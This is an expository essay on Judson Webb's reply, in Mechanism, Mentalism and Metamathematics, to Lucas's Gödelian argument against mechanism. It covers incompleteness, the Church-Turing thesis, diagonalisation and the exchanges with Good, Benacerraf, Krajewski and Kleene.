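# Judson Webb's Reply to the Lucas Gödelian Argument in "Mechanism, Mentalism, and Metamathematics"

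## Lucas's argument and how Webb came to answer it

The Gödelian argument in the philosophy of mind uses a theorem of mathematical logic against mechanism, the thesis that a machine can match the human mind, or at least its mathematical output. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines, because for any machine offered as a model of the mind, there is a truth that the machine cannot produce and a human being can recognise. Judson Chambers Webb, a philosopher at Boston University, at first hoped to prove the same thing, but in *Mechanism, Mentalism and Metamathematics* (1980) he argued that Gödel's theorem, taken together with Alan Turing's work on computation, protects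 mechanism.

Lucas wrote that since Newton, philosophers had felt forced either to treat people as determined automata or to set arbitrary limits to science. He thought a disproof of mechanism would remove perhaps the most compelling argument against human freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* adds that, if Lucas is right, his argument also refutes the computational theory of mind, which holds that the mind is a computer, and "strong" artificial intelligence, the view that people could in principle build a machine with all human cognitive abilities.

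### Formal systems and machines

A formal system is a language with axioms and rules of inference in which a mechanical procedure can check whether something is a proof. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences, and the last sentence is a theorem. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for the whole numbers under addition and multiplication.

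A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system need not be sound. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, points out that Gödel's own theorems yield consistent systems of arithmetic that prove falsehoods. Inconsistency is a worse defect than unsoundness alone, because in ordinary logic a contradiction entails everything, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language.

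A Turing machine is the idealised computer that Turing described in 1936, with finitely many instructions and an unlimited memory in the form of a tape divided into squares. At each step the machine follows one instruction and scans one square. It can write or erase a symbol there, move one square left or right, and go on to another instruction. For example, a machine programmed to square numbers starts with n strokes on the tape and halts with n² strokes. A set is recursively enumerable if some Turing machine can list its members one after another. Listing a set is weaker than deciding what belongs to it, because every member eventually appears on the list, but someone checking a non-member may wait for ever to learn that it does not belong. Turing showed that for some recursively enumerable sets, no machine can decide in every case whether something is a member.

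Results about Turing machines apply to rule-following in general only through the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever an effective method can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets four conditions for an effective method. It must consist of finitely many exact instructions, produce the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error, be something a person could work through with only paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity. Because the last condition is informal, logicians call the claim a thesis and not a theorem. Emil Post, an early contributor to the field, called the thesis a "working hypothesis" in need of "continual verification".

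Much of the evidence for the thesis is that different approaches led to the same class of functions. Alonzo Church used recursive functions and a calculus of repeated substitution, while Turing used machines. Gödel had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only once he knew Turing's analysis. In its 1936 form, the thesis concerns what a human being can calculate by rote. Lucas raises the separate question of whether the mind can do anything beyond that.

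For the purposes of Gödel's theorem, a machine that prints arithmetical statements is equivalent to a formal system. Feferman shows how to convert each into the other. To turn a formal system into a machine, one assigns a code number to every sentence and every proof, then has a machine check each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to see whether it codes a proof. If it does, the machine prints the last line of that proof; if not, it prints a fixed theorem. Its output is exactly the theorems of the system. To turn a machine into a formal system, one discards any output that is not a sentence and adds everything that follows logically from the rest. The result is the set of theorems of some formal system.

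The second direction also requires that a mechanical check can recognise the axioms. A list printed by a machine may not allow this because, as with non-members above, a sentence that has not yet been printed might still appear later. The logician William Craig solved this problem by taking as the nth axiom the nth printed sentence joined to itself by "and" n times. The checker counts the repetitions, runs the machine until it has printed n sentences, and compares the nth with the repeated sentence.

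In Lucas's plainer version, a machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, any run of the machine, however long, becomes a written proof. This still holds if the machine has a randomising device (Lucas imagines one that counts disintegrating radium atoms), provided that the device chooses only among moves the rules permit.

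### The incompleteness theorems

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form Feferman uses, for any consistent formal system S that includes PA, there is an arithmetical sentence G that is true but not provable in S. G is the Gödel sentence of S, and different systems generally have different Gödel sentences.

The code numbers do the first part of the work. They turn "n codes a proof in S of the sentence numbered m" into a relation between numbers, so that "S does not prove the sentence numbered m" is itself a statement of arithmetic. The second part is diagonalisation, which means building an object that differs from the nth item of a list at the nth place, and so is missing from the list. Given a list of infinite strings of 0s and 1s, for example, one writes down the string whose nth digit is the opposite of the nth digit of the nth string. Gödel adapted the device to construct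 a sentence G for which PA proves the equivalence

G if and only if S does not prove G.

If S proved G, some number would code the proof, and S could verify this by calculation. S would then prove "S proves G", which is equivalent to not-G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that S does not prove G.

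Everything here depends on the "if". Write Con(S) for the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of S. Gödel saw that PA can carry out the whole argument of the last paragraph, so that PA proves

if Con(S), then G.

If S proved Con(S), it would therefore also prove G, which a consistent S cannot do. So no consistent formal system that includes PA proves its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

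Lucas makes a small mistake in his informal account of the proof when he writes that a consistent system can prove nothing false. This is true only of sound systems. PA plus the negation of its own Gödel sentence is consistent if PA is, but it proves a falsehood. Lucas describes such systems later in the same paper and calls them unsound though not inconsistent. The mistake does not affect his argument, because the proof needs only consistency. The distinction still matters, because knowing that a machine is sound means knowing much more than that it is consistent.

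### The argument in four steps

Lucas's reasoning breaks into four steps, and the disputes about it fall at different places.

1. *A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.* Its possible outputs correspond to the theorems of that system. For machines in general, this rests on the Church-Turing thesis, so the question whether incompleteness supports mechanism or undermines it begins here.
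2. *A machine model of the mind must produce truths of arithmetic,* because people produce them. Webb's dispute with Lucas does not turn on this step.
3. *If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce its Gödel sentence.* This is the first incompleteness theorem, and the mathematics is secure. What remains open is whether such a limit counts against mechanism at all, and who is entitled to say that the machine is consistent.
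4. *We can see that the Gödel sentence is true.* One test of this step is whether a machine can do the same thing. Another is whether we know the machine to be consistent, since the theorem delivers G only on that condition.

Lucas concludes from these that no machine is an adequate model of the mind, and he calls the Gödelian formula "the Achilles' heel of the cybernetical machine."

Lucas concludes that for every machine there is some sentence that defeats it, not that a single sentence defeats every machine. He compares this to the fact that every number has a greater one, although no number is greater than all the others. A mechanist can respond by adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas can start again. He describes the exchange as a game in which the mechanist must first put forward a definite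 model, and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. His term for winning a round is to "out-Goedel" the machine.

Turing had already played down such victories in 1950, observing that a person who catches out one machine has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine and not over all machines at once. Lucas replies that the issue is whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, and that any difference, however trivial, settles it. This seems right as a reply to Turing, because if mechanism claims that some one machine can do everything the mind can do, then one failure for each candidate refutes it. But the reply also makes the argument depend almost entirely on the fourth step, because Lucas must be able to see the truth of the Gödel sentence for whatever machine the mechanist produces, not just for the systems in logic textbooks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy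 reports that in 1990 he described the argument as a "schema" for disproving any plausible mechanist thesis that might come along, and said he was not offering a simple knock-down proof that minds are inherently better than machines.

### Webb's change of mind

Webb at first shared Lucas's aim of refuting mechanism with Gödel's theorem. In the preface to his book, he recalls several "abortive" attempts to do so, which had made him familiar with the pitfalls and especially with the "double edged nature of incompleteness arguments". He then wrote a paper against Lucas as a graduate student, published in the journal *Philosophy of Science* as *Metamathematics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1968), with thanks to his teacher Raymond Nelson. His general complaint was that philosophers who draw lessons about the mind from these theorems extend Church's thesis prematurely. Lucas (1971) published a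 rejoinder under the same title.

The larger change concerned David Hilbert. Formalism here means Hilbert's programme of securing mathematics by treating it as formal systems and proving them consistent by finite methods. On the usual view, Gödel's second theorem ended this programme, because no finite method can prove the consistency of a consistent system that already contains all finite methods. Webb had planned to model a refutation of mechanism on this refutation of formalism, which he describes as almost universally accepted. In his version, the machine would presumably have taken the place of Hilbert's finite methods and been unable to match the human grasp of consistency.

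The plan failed because Webb kept running into questions in the philosophy of mathematics that he could only beg. Feferman describes one weakness in the refutation of Hilbert, which may or may not have been among those that troubled Webb. The refutation needs the premise that some definite formal system contains every finite method. John von Neumann conjectured that PA does. Gödel did not accept this at first but did within a few years, while Hilbert apparently never conceded that the theorem had doomed his programme. Webb went back to the foundational writings of Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays, and decided that he had bought the standard refutation "all too naively and uncritically". By then he had come to think that Gödel's work was good for both formalism and mechanism. He pursued the idea in a dissertation read by Nelson and Howard Stein, and Stein's suggestions for reorganising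 it helped turn it into the book.

D. Reidel published the 277-page book in its Synthese Library series in 1980. It has four chapters and a short summary. In the opening chapter, "Mechanism: Some Historical Notes", Webb starts with Descartes, who used the cuckoo clock as his model for living organisms, and argues that the thesis that organisms are machines needs a more general concept of machine than clockwork. "Mind, Number, and the Infinite" covers the mind's supposed grasp of the infinite and Richard Dedekind's theory of the whole numbers. The longest chapter, "The Mental, the Finite, and the Formal", runs just over a hundred pages and begins with Leopold Kronecker's demand that every mathematical definition come with a method for deciding whether an object satisfies it. "Effectiveness Mechanized" covers the Church-Turing thesis and Turing's machines. Its motto is from Post, who rejects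 as invalid the conclusion that man is not a machine.

Webb's book is subtitled "An Essay on Finitism." Finitism, broadly, is the view that mathematics should rest on finite objects and finite procedures, and the opening of Webb's *Concluding Summary* suggests how it connects to the book's subject. Dedekind based the whole numbers, and the functions defined on them step by step, on a theory of infinite sets, and he located those sets in the mind. Then paradoxes turned up in set theory. Kronecker and others wanted instead to build mathematics up from the numbers and their effective functions. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument seemed to refute them, since it produces something outside any given list. But Jules Richard showed that the same reasoning leads to paradox. If one lists everything definable in finitely many words and then diagonalises, one has defined, in finitely many words, an object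 that is missing from the list.

The question of how much finite rules can do was thus already old when Turing described a machine with finitely many instructions. Kronecker had asked it about definitions, and Hilbert had asked it about proofs of consistency. If this reading of the subtitle is right, the question of mechanism is the same question asked about the mind, and Lucas's argument is a late claim that there is something finite rules cannot capture.

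Webb soon returned to the subject in *Gödel's theorems and Church's thesis* (Webb, 1983). He opens by describing the attempts to refute mechanism as "uneven" in quality and most of the criticisms of them as equally uneven, including his own 1968 criticism of Lucas. He judges the refined attempts that followed to be "still inconclusive".

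## Can a machine take the same step as Lucas?

Lucas wins a round of his game by using a description of the mechanist's machine to find a truth that the machine cannot prove. Gödel's proof includes a procedure for doing this by calculation, without insight into what the machine's axioms mean. Webb's central reply is that this procedure is effective, so a machine can follow it too.

Stanisław Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, reports that Webb claimed on page 151 of his 1980 book that one could regard the mechanisation of diagonalisation as the essence of Gödel's work. On page 230, Webb sets out the algorithm in technical detail and uses it against Lucas, in a passage that Lucas (2003) quotes in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first read in 1990. Webb argues that Lucas can be confident of finding a weak spot in every machine only because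 Gödel's construction is effective. But if Lucas has an effective way to stump any machine, "then there must be a machine which does this too." That machine also has a weak spot, since, as Krajewski notes, one can apply the algorithm to its own number.

Webb had taken a different approach to Lucas in his 1968 paper, *Metamathematics and the Philosophy of Mind*. He used methods due to Post and the logician Raymond Smullyan to present the theorems of Gödel and Church as pure mathematics, then attacked Lucas's use of Gödel's theorem to separate conscious beings from unconscious ones. He argued that attempts to extract philosophy from such theorems only dramatise the constructivity problem, which is roughly the question of what it takes to have actually constructed a mathematical object or carried out a procedure. He thought nobody could treat the question of minds and machines coherently until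 someone clarified that problem. By 1980 he was prepared to answer the question, and he based his answer mainly on the effectiveness of Gödel's construction.

Others had noticed the importance of effectiveness before him. Post held as early as 1924, before Gödel had begun his research, that we can mechanise whatever we can be "completely conscious" of. According to Krajewski, Post called this the "Axiom of Reducibility for Finite Operations", and it amounts to an early version of the Church-Turing thesis. Post was also drawn to the conclusion Lucas later reached. In a paper written in 1941 but published only in 1965, he wrote that once someone has made a machine, we could prove a theorem that it does not prove. On reflection he drew the weaker conclusion that man cannot construct a machine which does all the thinking he can. This leaves open the possibility that human beings are machines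 too complicated for human beings to build.

### An illustration with lists of numbers

The following example does not come from Webb. It has the same diagonal pattern as Gödel's proof but requires almost none of the work.

We can number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that we can work out any program from its number and any number from its program. Each program prints whole numbers as it runs, perhaps forever. Some programs eventually print their own number and some never do. If program n never prints n, we call n an *omitted number*.

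Now suppose that program e lists only omitted numbers, though perhaps not all of them. If it listed e, then e would be an omitted number, which by definition means that program e never lists e. This is a contradiction, so program e never lists e. Therefore e is an omitted number that is missing from the program's list.

The statement "program e never lists e" corresponds to the Gödel sentence here. We have just seen that it is true and that program e will never supply it. But a machine can find it as well, because the number to add is always the program's own number, which a machine can calculate from the program's text. The machine can also add the missing number by writing a new program that first prints e and then does whatever program e does. Let e₁ be the number of this new program. Since e is an omitted number, program e₁ still lists only omitted numbers. It therefore improves on program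 e, but by the same reasoning it never lists e₁.

The argument above assumes that program e lists only omitted numbers. If the program instead prints 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, it eventually prints e, so e is not an omitted number and the answer "e belongs on the list" is false. But if program e wrongly lists 7 and never lists e, the answer is still true, although the argument no longer proves it.

The rule returns e in each of these cases, and applying it is just as mechanical when the answer is false as when it is true. A person who applies it without checking the supposition also risks a false answer. A machine that applied the rule to every program would return every number, including the numbers of programs that do list themselves. Krajewski uses the same pattern of reasoning to prove that any effective rule for out-Gödeling gives jointly inconsistent answers if it has to answer every consistent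 machine.

### Another machine, or the same one?

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas already considers a mechanist who gives the machine a "Gödelizing operator", a routine that constructs the machine's Gödel sentence, produces it as true, and then repeats the procedure on the strengthened system as often as required. Lucas answers, as he does when the mechanist adds a single sentence, that this is a new machine, which he can out-Gödel in turn. He adds that even if the operator supplies infinitely many axioms, some finite rule must specify them, and a mind can take that rule into account.

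In *Human and Machine Logic*, first published in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good (2003) agreed that a human operator can always print the theorem that a given program misses. But he called this victory "a hollow one", because a second computer loaded with Gödel's construction could do the operator's job. He raised a similar objection to any claim that people can always improve a program. If the anti-mechanist describes how to make the improvement, someone can program it, and if he does not, he has not made a case.

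Lucas (2003), in a rejoinder also called *Human and Machine Logic*, objected that the second computer was not the one the mechanist had put forward. He conceded that a contest of one-upmanship would end in a draw, since each side can always outdo the other. But he had proposed a "matching game", in which the mechanist names a particular machine as the equal of a particular person, and another machine's success does not show that the named machine is that person's equal.

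This is essentially Lucas's reply to Turing again, and it is right about the rules of the game. But Good's observation concerns what Lucas may infer about himself from winning repeatedly. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, another 1967 paper, the Princeton philosopher Paul Benacerraf (2003) grants for the sake of argument that Lucas can find a flaw in any machine the mechanist constructs. Benacerraf says this does not prove Lucas's point, because a machine might conceivably be able to do the same.

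Suppose Lucas's own mathematical output is that of some consistent machine L. Given a description of L, he can use Gödel's method to construct its Gödel sentence, G. He can then prove "if L is consistent, then G", and so can L. Benacerraf makes the same observation about a machine he calls Maud, which can apply Gödel's argument to its own system and derive the corresponding conditional. If Lucas also asserts G itself as proved, then G belongs to L's output, and L is inconsistent, contrary to the supposition. So a machine could find the Gödel sentence of every machine it encountered, including itself, as long as it asserted only the conditional when it did not know the machine to be consistent. To show that he is not such a machine, Lucas would have to be entitled to assert a Gödel sentence unconditionally in cases where no machine in his position could.

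### Webb's dilemma

On page 232, Webb generalises the point into what he calls "the basic dilemma confronting anti-mechanism". The dilemma rests on (T), his version of the Church-Turing thesis for humanly effective procedures. Suppose an anti-mechanist relies on some construction to show that he is not a machine. If the construction is effective enough for him to be sure of it, then (T) implies that a machine can simulate it, so his ability to carry it out does not distinguish him from a machine. If it is not effective, (T) does not apply, but he loses the guarantee that the construction works for any machine, which is what made Gödel's theorem attractive.

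Webb applies this to out-Gödeling itself. A machine can model our behaviour when we apply Gödel's argument to one machine after another. He says it is therefore wrong to infer from this behaviour that no machine can model us, because the same inference would force us to conclude that "certain machines cannot be modelled by any machine!"

Webb's argument on page 230 is more secure than the dilemma because it hardly needs the Church-Turing thesis. We can write down a program that constructs Gödel sentences, so we don't have to infer from a general principle that some machine can do it. Krajewski makes this point when he says that our attitude to the thesis is irrelevant as long as we know the code of the machine to be out-Gödeled. The dilemma does depend on (T), which itself needs support, because it is meant to cover every effective construction an anti-mechanist might think of, including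 ones that nobody has yet programmed. In 1968 Webb had accused philosophers of extending Church's thesis prematurely, and an opponent could ask whether (T) does the same.

How much the dilemma proves depends on how we interpret the anti-mechanist's claim. It works against anyone who offers a method that demonstrably defeats every machine. But it does not rule out that people have abilities that are not effective, only that they can establish this by exercising an effective one. Lucas took the position that this leaves open.

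### A procedure or a style of arguing

Lucas answered Webb's early paper in his 1971 rejoinder. Webb later noted Lucas's admission that applying Gödel's theorem to minds and machines "is difficult". Lucas replies to the dilemma in his retrospect, where he calls Webb's critique "sustained and searching" but rejects what he takes to be its core assumption, that an informal argument is invalid unless someone can formalise it.

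Lucas distinguishes two senses of "Gödelian argument". The first is a refutation of a particular machine according to an exact specification, and he accepts that one could program a machine to carry it out. The second is "a certain style of arguing", inspired by Gödel's proof but never completely specified, so he says nobody can program it, although an intelligent mind can understand it and apply it to new cases. Lucas admits that he cannot prove to a "hide-bound mechanist" that the mind can always go on in this way, but he thinks we may still come to a well-grounded confidence that it can.

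Lucas imagines a mechanist who answers "Sez you" and asks for a program. A machine could run any program Lucas supplied, but the mechanist remains sceptical if he supplies none. Lucas compares this with a philosopher who denies that there are unobserved objects and demands to be shown one. He calls the mechanist's position "invulnerable but unconvincing", because it allows nothing to count as evidence against it. The complaint is fair against anyone who accepts only programs as evidence of what a mind can do.

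Lucas's positive case relies on an analogy with mathematical induction. A strict finitist might concede that 0 has some property, and that whenever a number has it the next number does too, but refuse to conclude that all numbers have it. Lucas can refute him about any particular number by working up to it from 0. Lucas can also be quite confident of the general conclusion, although he has no proof of it that the finitist would accept. Similarly, Lucas says, each refutation of a machine is effective, and it may be rational to claim that he can refute them all even if that claim is not effective.

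The analogy shows that a person can be justified in going beyond the rules a particular opponent accepts, but not that the person is going beyond all rules. Induction is itself a rule, one that PA contains, and a machine equipped with it can draw the conclusion that the finitist refuses. The example describes a move from a weaker system to a stronger one, and in the illustration with lists a program made such a move by adding the missing number. Lucas concedes much of this, since he allows that we can always formalise an argument after the event. He claims only that whatever formalisation we adopt, some clearly valid arguments will remain outside it. But his argument also requires that no machine can match the mind's successive extensions of its own rules, and he offers little more in support of this than our sense that we have "got the hang" of them.

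Krajewski argues that the distinction begs the question. He sees nothing informal in out-Gödeling, because the Gödel sentence depends only on the machine's place in a list of all Turing machines, and finding that sentence is a definite mathematical step. If informal reasoning turns out to be mechanical too, the distinction does not help Lucas. If it is not, then Lucas has assumed that the mind has powers no machine has, which is what he set out to prove.

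Krajewski's charge seems right, but it does not show that Lucas is mistaken about the mind. A philosopher who already had another reason to think that human reasoning is not bound by rules could accept Webb's dilemma, admit that his own argument is not effective, and keep his opinion. He could not then present Gödel's theorem as the reason for that opinion.

### Repeating the step without end

A mind might still outlast every machine if the two sides kept playing. The programs e, e₁, e₂ and so on suggest how the game would develop, with each new program repairing the gap in the one before. Since the repair is mechanical, a single program can generate the whole series and list all the missing numbers together with everything on the original list. Let f be this program's number. Program f lists only omitted numbers, so it fails to list f, and the repairs start again.

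Keeping track of such a process requires transfinite ordinals, which extend the numbering of positions in a sequence beyond the finite ones. The first position after all the finite positions 0, 1, 2 and so on is called ω. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, with many more beyond that. Lucas's Gödelizing operator takes the mechanist to ω, and the mind's reply takes the game to ω + 1. Good points out that the machine at stage ω is still an ordinary one, because it can be specified in finite terms, with the original axioms and a finite number of extra rules.

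The step from one ordinal to the next always follows the same recipe. Positions such as ω and ω + ω are harder because they have no immediate predecessor. To reach one, someone has to find a finite description of all the earlier positions, and no single method covers every case. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that no program can produce names for all the ordinals that programs can describe.

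Turing studied the process in 1939, in a paper that was not about mechanism, and Feferman took it further in 1962. As Krajewski summarises their findings, the process eventually settles every statement that all whole numbers have some mechanically checkable property. Gödel sentences are statements of this kind, but the result does not remove incompleteness, because it depends on how one describes the ordinals. For any true statement of this kind, Turing could find a description of ω + 1 under which the statement becomes provable at that stage. But to recognise that it describes an ordinal, one must in effect already know that the statement is true.

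Turing called this act of recognition intuitive, and wanted mathematicians to rely on it as little as possible and to mark clearly where they did. Lucas takes him to accept that the mind can recognise new ordinals that no algorithm can, though without drawing Gödel's anti-mechanist conclusion. But in the remarks Lucas quotes, Turing says only that some steps in these proofs are not mechanical, which leaves open whether a machine of another design could produce the same judgements.

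Good concluded that an anti-mechanist should base any case on transfinite counting rather than Gödel's theorem, though he did not expect the case to succeed. He wrote that calling transfinite counting "creative" is no evidence that nobody can formalise it, and he believed that a well-written program could count as far as any man. Douglas Hofstadter used the theorem of Church and Kleene in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* to argue that, since no algorithm can apply Gödel's method to every kind of system, any human being will also eventually be unable to apply it.

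Lucas gives two answers to Hofstadter. The first is that Hofstadter assumes the mind has the same limits as a machine, which is the point at issue. This is correct, and it mirrors Krajewski's objection to Lucas. The second is that the mechanist has to devise the descriptions at the difficult positions, while the mind "needs only to go on to the next one", which is always easy. Constructing the next Gödel sentence is certainly easy, which is why a machine can do it. Knowing that the sentence is true is harder, because its truth depends on whether the system built up so far, including whatever the mechanist added at the difficult positions, is consistent.

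The philosopher Stewart Shapiro, whom Krajewski quotes, examined the transfinite version of the debate in 1998 and again in 2016, and found no support in it for either side. The Church-Kleene theorem limits what programs can do. To win the argument, Lucas would also have to show that people can go on recognising genuine descriptions of ordinals where every program fails, while the mechanist would have to show that some program can recognise all the descriptions that people can.

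## Does incompleteness support mechanism?

If Webb is right that a machine can carry out Gödel's construction, Lucas's argument against mechanism fails, but that is not evidence for mechanism. Webb goes further in the preface to his book, where he calls the Church-Turing thesis "the principal bastion protecting mechanism" and describes Gödel's work as perhaps the best thing that ever happened to mechanism and formalism.

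Mechanism needs Church's thesis to be true. If someone had a method for calculating by rote a function that no Turing machine computes, the thesis would be false, and that person, given enough time and paper, would produce results that no machine could match. It is less clear how a theorem about unprovable sentences could protect the thesis.

Hodes (1984) reviewed Webb's book in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a review in 1986. In 1987 Kleene discussed several of the book's points in a short paper, which includes an argument connecting incompleteness with Church's thesis.

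### If arithmetic were complete

A formal system is complete if it proves either S or not-S for every sentence S in its language. Kleene (1987) states in *Reflections on Church's thesis* that the completeness of a system of the kind Gödel studied would contradict Church's thesis. One way to fill in the steps is with Turing's result that no machine can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts.

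Suppose some formal system for arithmetic is both complete and sound. For any program n, we can write "program n halts" as a sentence of arithmetic. To find out whether it is true, we go through the system's proofs in order until we reach a proof of the sentence or of its negation. The search must end because the system is complete, and it gives the right answer because the system is sound. We would then have an effective method for a question that no Turing machine can decide, so Church's thesis would be false.

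The argument also works in reverse. If Church's thesis is true, no such system is complete. Kleene reports that he began using the thesis to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem as soon as Church made it public.

### Kleene's attempt to refute the thesis

In 1933 Church proposed that the effectively calculable functions are exactly those definable in the λ-calculus, his calculus of substitution. Kleene at first "sat down to disprove it" by diagonalisation, as he recalls in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981).

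Suppose we have an effective list of functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, each of which gives a whole number for every whole-number input. Define a new function by

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

If f₀(0) = 4, f₁(1) = 0 and f₂(2) = 9, for example, then g begins 5, 1, 10. Anyone can calculate g(n) by finding fₙ on the list, applying it to n and adding 1. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. Therefore, no effective list of functions that always give a value can include every effectively calculable function.

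This argument does rule out one early candidate, the primitive recursive functions, which Gödel used in 1931. We build these functions up from very simple ones by fixed rules, in the way that repeated addition gives multiplication. We can list them effectively and they always give a value, so g is calculable but not primitive recursive. Wilhelm Ackermann had already published another such function in 1928. The general scheme for defining primitive recursive functions goes back to Dedekind, and Webb writes in his *Concluding Summary* that diagonal reasoning led to "recursions far transcending" any formal principle like Dedekind's.

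Kleene hoped to refute Church's proposal the same way, but soon saw that he could not carry out the diagonalisation effectively. He says he became "overnight a supporter of the thesis". The difficulty is that some calculations never finish. A program that searches for the smallest number with a certain property will run forever if no number has that property. A list of everything that programs compute therefore includes functions that have no value for some inputs.

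On that list, g is harmless. Since we can calculate it by a program, it must be on the list at some position k, so that g = fₖ. For the input k, this gives

g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1.

No number equals itself plus one, so g(k) has no value. To calculate g(k), the machine must first run program k on input k. But program k computes g, so this run also begins by running program k on input k, and the machine never gets to add 1.

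Kleene could have revived his attack with an effective way to list just the programs that always give a value. A complete and sound system of arithmetic would also have been enough. Let f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on now be the functions computed by the programs that always give a value, in the order of their program numbers. We cannot list these programs effectively, but we can define the list in arithmetic, so we can write "g(n) = m" as an arithmetical sentence. For each n, the system would prove this sentence for exactly one m, and we could find that m by searching through the proofs. The function g would then be effectively calculable, although no program computes it.

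If a complete system existed, the same reasoning would refute any other exact definition of effective calculability that we could state in arithmetic, because people could always calculate more than the definition allowed. This is probably the best argument for Webb's claim, because it means that incompleteness permits an exact definition.

### From protection to evidence

It does not follow that incompleteness is evidence for the thesis. A Turing machine can search through the proofs of a system such as PA and check them. If PA were complete and sound, a Turing machine could use this search to decide which programs halt. Turing proved, without relying on the thesis, that no Turing machine can do this. So if PA is sound, it is incomplete whether or not the thesis is true.

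A complete formal system of arithmetic would threaten the thesis if people could check its proofs by an effective method that no Turing machine could carry out. Gödel's 1931 paper did not rule out such a system because, as Cassou-Noguès (2008) explains in *Gödel et la thèse de Turing*, logicians then had no general definition of calculability. They can rule it out now if they equate effective checking with checking by a Turing machine, but this assumes the thesis. *Reflections on Mechanism* (1988), a Columbia dissertation, likewise holds that the general form of the incompleteness theorems needs an exact notion of formal system, which the thesis supplies. Arguing from the incompleteness of every possible formal system to the truth of the thesis is therefore circular.

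The same problem affects a related argument of Gödel's. He was impressed that computability is "absolute", meaning that moving to a stronger formal system does not make any more functions computable. Proving this for all formal systems requires an exact definition of a formal system. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, finds "a subtle circularity" in using computable functions to define formal systems and then using the absoluteness result to justify the definition of computability.

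Kleene's failure is better evidence because he did not know beforehand how his attempt would end, and because the same method succeeds against the primitive recursive functions. But it is still limited evidence. Turing's 1939 paper introduced the idea of machines that can consult an "oracle". Suppose the oracle correctly answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts. These machines compute functions that no ordinary Turing machine can, yet diagonalising out of the functions they compute fails as Kleene's attempt did, because g again has no value at its own position. Since diagonalisation fails against both this class and the smaller class of Turing-computable functions, its failure does not show which of them, if either, contains exactly the effective functions.

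Kleene had found more direct evidence in the preceding two years. He and Church kept thinking of calculable functions, and Kleene kept finding definitions for them in the λ-calculus. One of his examples is the predecessor function, which in effect subtracts 1. Church had almost convinced himself that it had no such definition when Kleene thought of one early in 1932. If any of these functions had lacked a definition, the thesis would have been false. This evidence, like Turing's analysis of calculation, does not depend on incompleteness.

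The history of the thesis also bears on how much mechanism owes to Gödel. On page 16 of his book, Webb wrote that Gödel's work had laid the foundation for the results of Church and Turing. Kleene objected that Church's and Turing's approaches had "quite independent roots" and would have led to their main results even without Gödel's 1931 paper. Webb's 1983 essay *Gödel's theorems and Church's thesis* had again placed Church's undecidability theorems in the "suite" of Gödel's.

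Kleene was at Princeton at the time. Church was already teaching the logic from which λ-definability came when von Neumann lectured on Gödel's results in the autumn of 1931. Turing learned of the Princeton work only when his own paper was ready to submit. The Princeton work was not completely independent of Gödel's, since Kleene says he knew from Gödel's paper how to use code numbers, which he needed for a central theorem of his own in 1936. But if Kleene's account is right, much of the evidence for the thesis would exist even if Gödel had never proved his theorem.

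### Gödel's objection to Turing

Gödel did not think his work supported mechanism. Sieg reports that in a 1939 logic course at Notre Dame, Gödel claimed that no machine would ever replace the human mind. He argued from the fact that no machine can decide every question of elementary logic. He later wrote that his theorems set limits to pure formalism in mathematics, not to human reason. In a note published in 1972, he accused Turing of a "philosophical error".

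Gödel's note concerns Turing's assumption that a person who is calculating uses only finitely many states of mind. Turing argued that if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. Webb reports Gödel's reply on page 222 of his book. Gödel agreed that the number is finite at each stage of the mind's development but saw no reason why it should not grow without limit. In the note, which *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) reproduces, he says that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", because we come to understand abstract terms more precisely and keep acquiring new ones. His example is the axioms of infinity in set theory, a series asserting the existence of larger and larger infinite sets. He admits that nobody understands this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

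The fact that a mind is finite at every stage does not prove that a machine could match its whole development. A mind could, in principle, know at stage n whether each of the first n programs halts. A machine could match this mind at any one stage with a finite table of answers, but no Turing machine could produce the whole series of tables.

Unlimited growth does not show that the mind is more than a machine either. The logician Hao Wang pointed out that the stages of this growth might follow one another in a computable way, in which case a single machine could modify itself to match each stage in turn. The machine would not need unlimited internal states. Turing's universal machine, which imitates any other machine by reading its description from a tape, has a fixed number of states but can use the tape to keep track of more and more complicated ones. Gödel and the mechanist therefore disagree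 about whether the mind develops in a computable way.

Kleene denied that Gödel's point could have "any bearing" on which functions are effectively calculable, and noted that Webb had argued the same. For Kleene, an algorithm is a fixed set of instructions that one person can communicate completely to another before the calculation begins. The imaginary mind with its growing table has no such instructions. Gödel had suggested that systematic methods might exist for developing the mind's grasp of abstract terms, and Kleene called this "pie in the sky".

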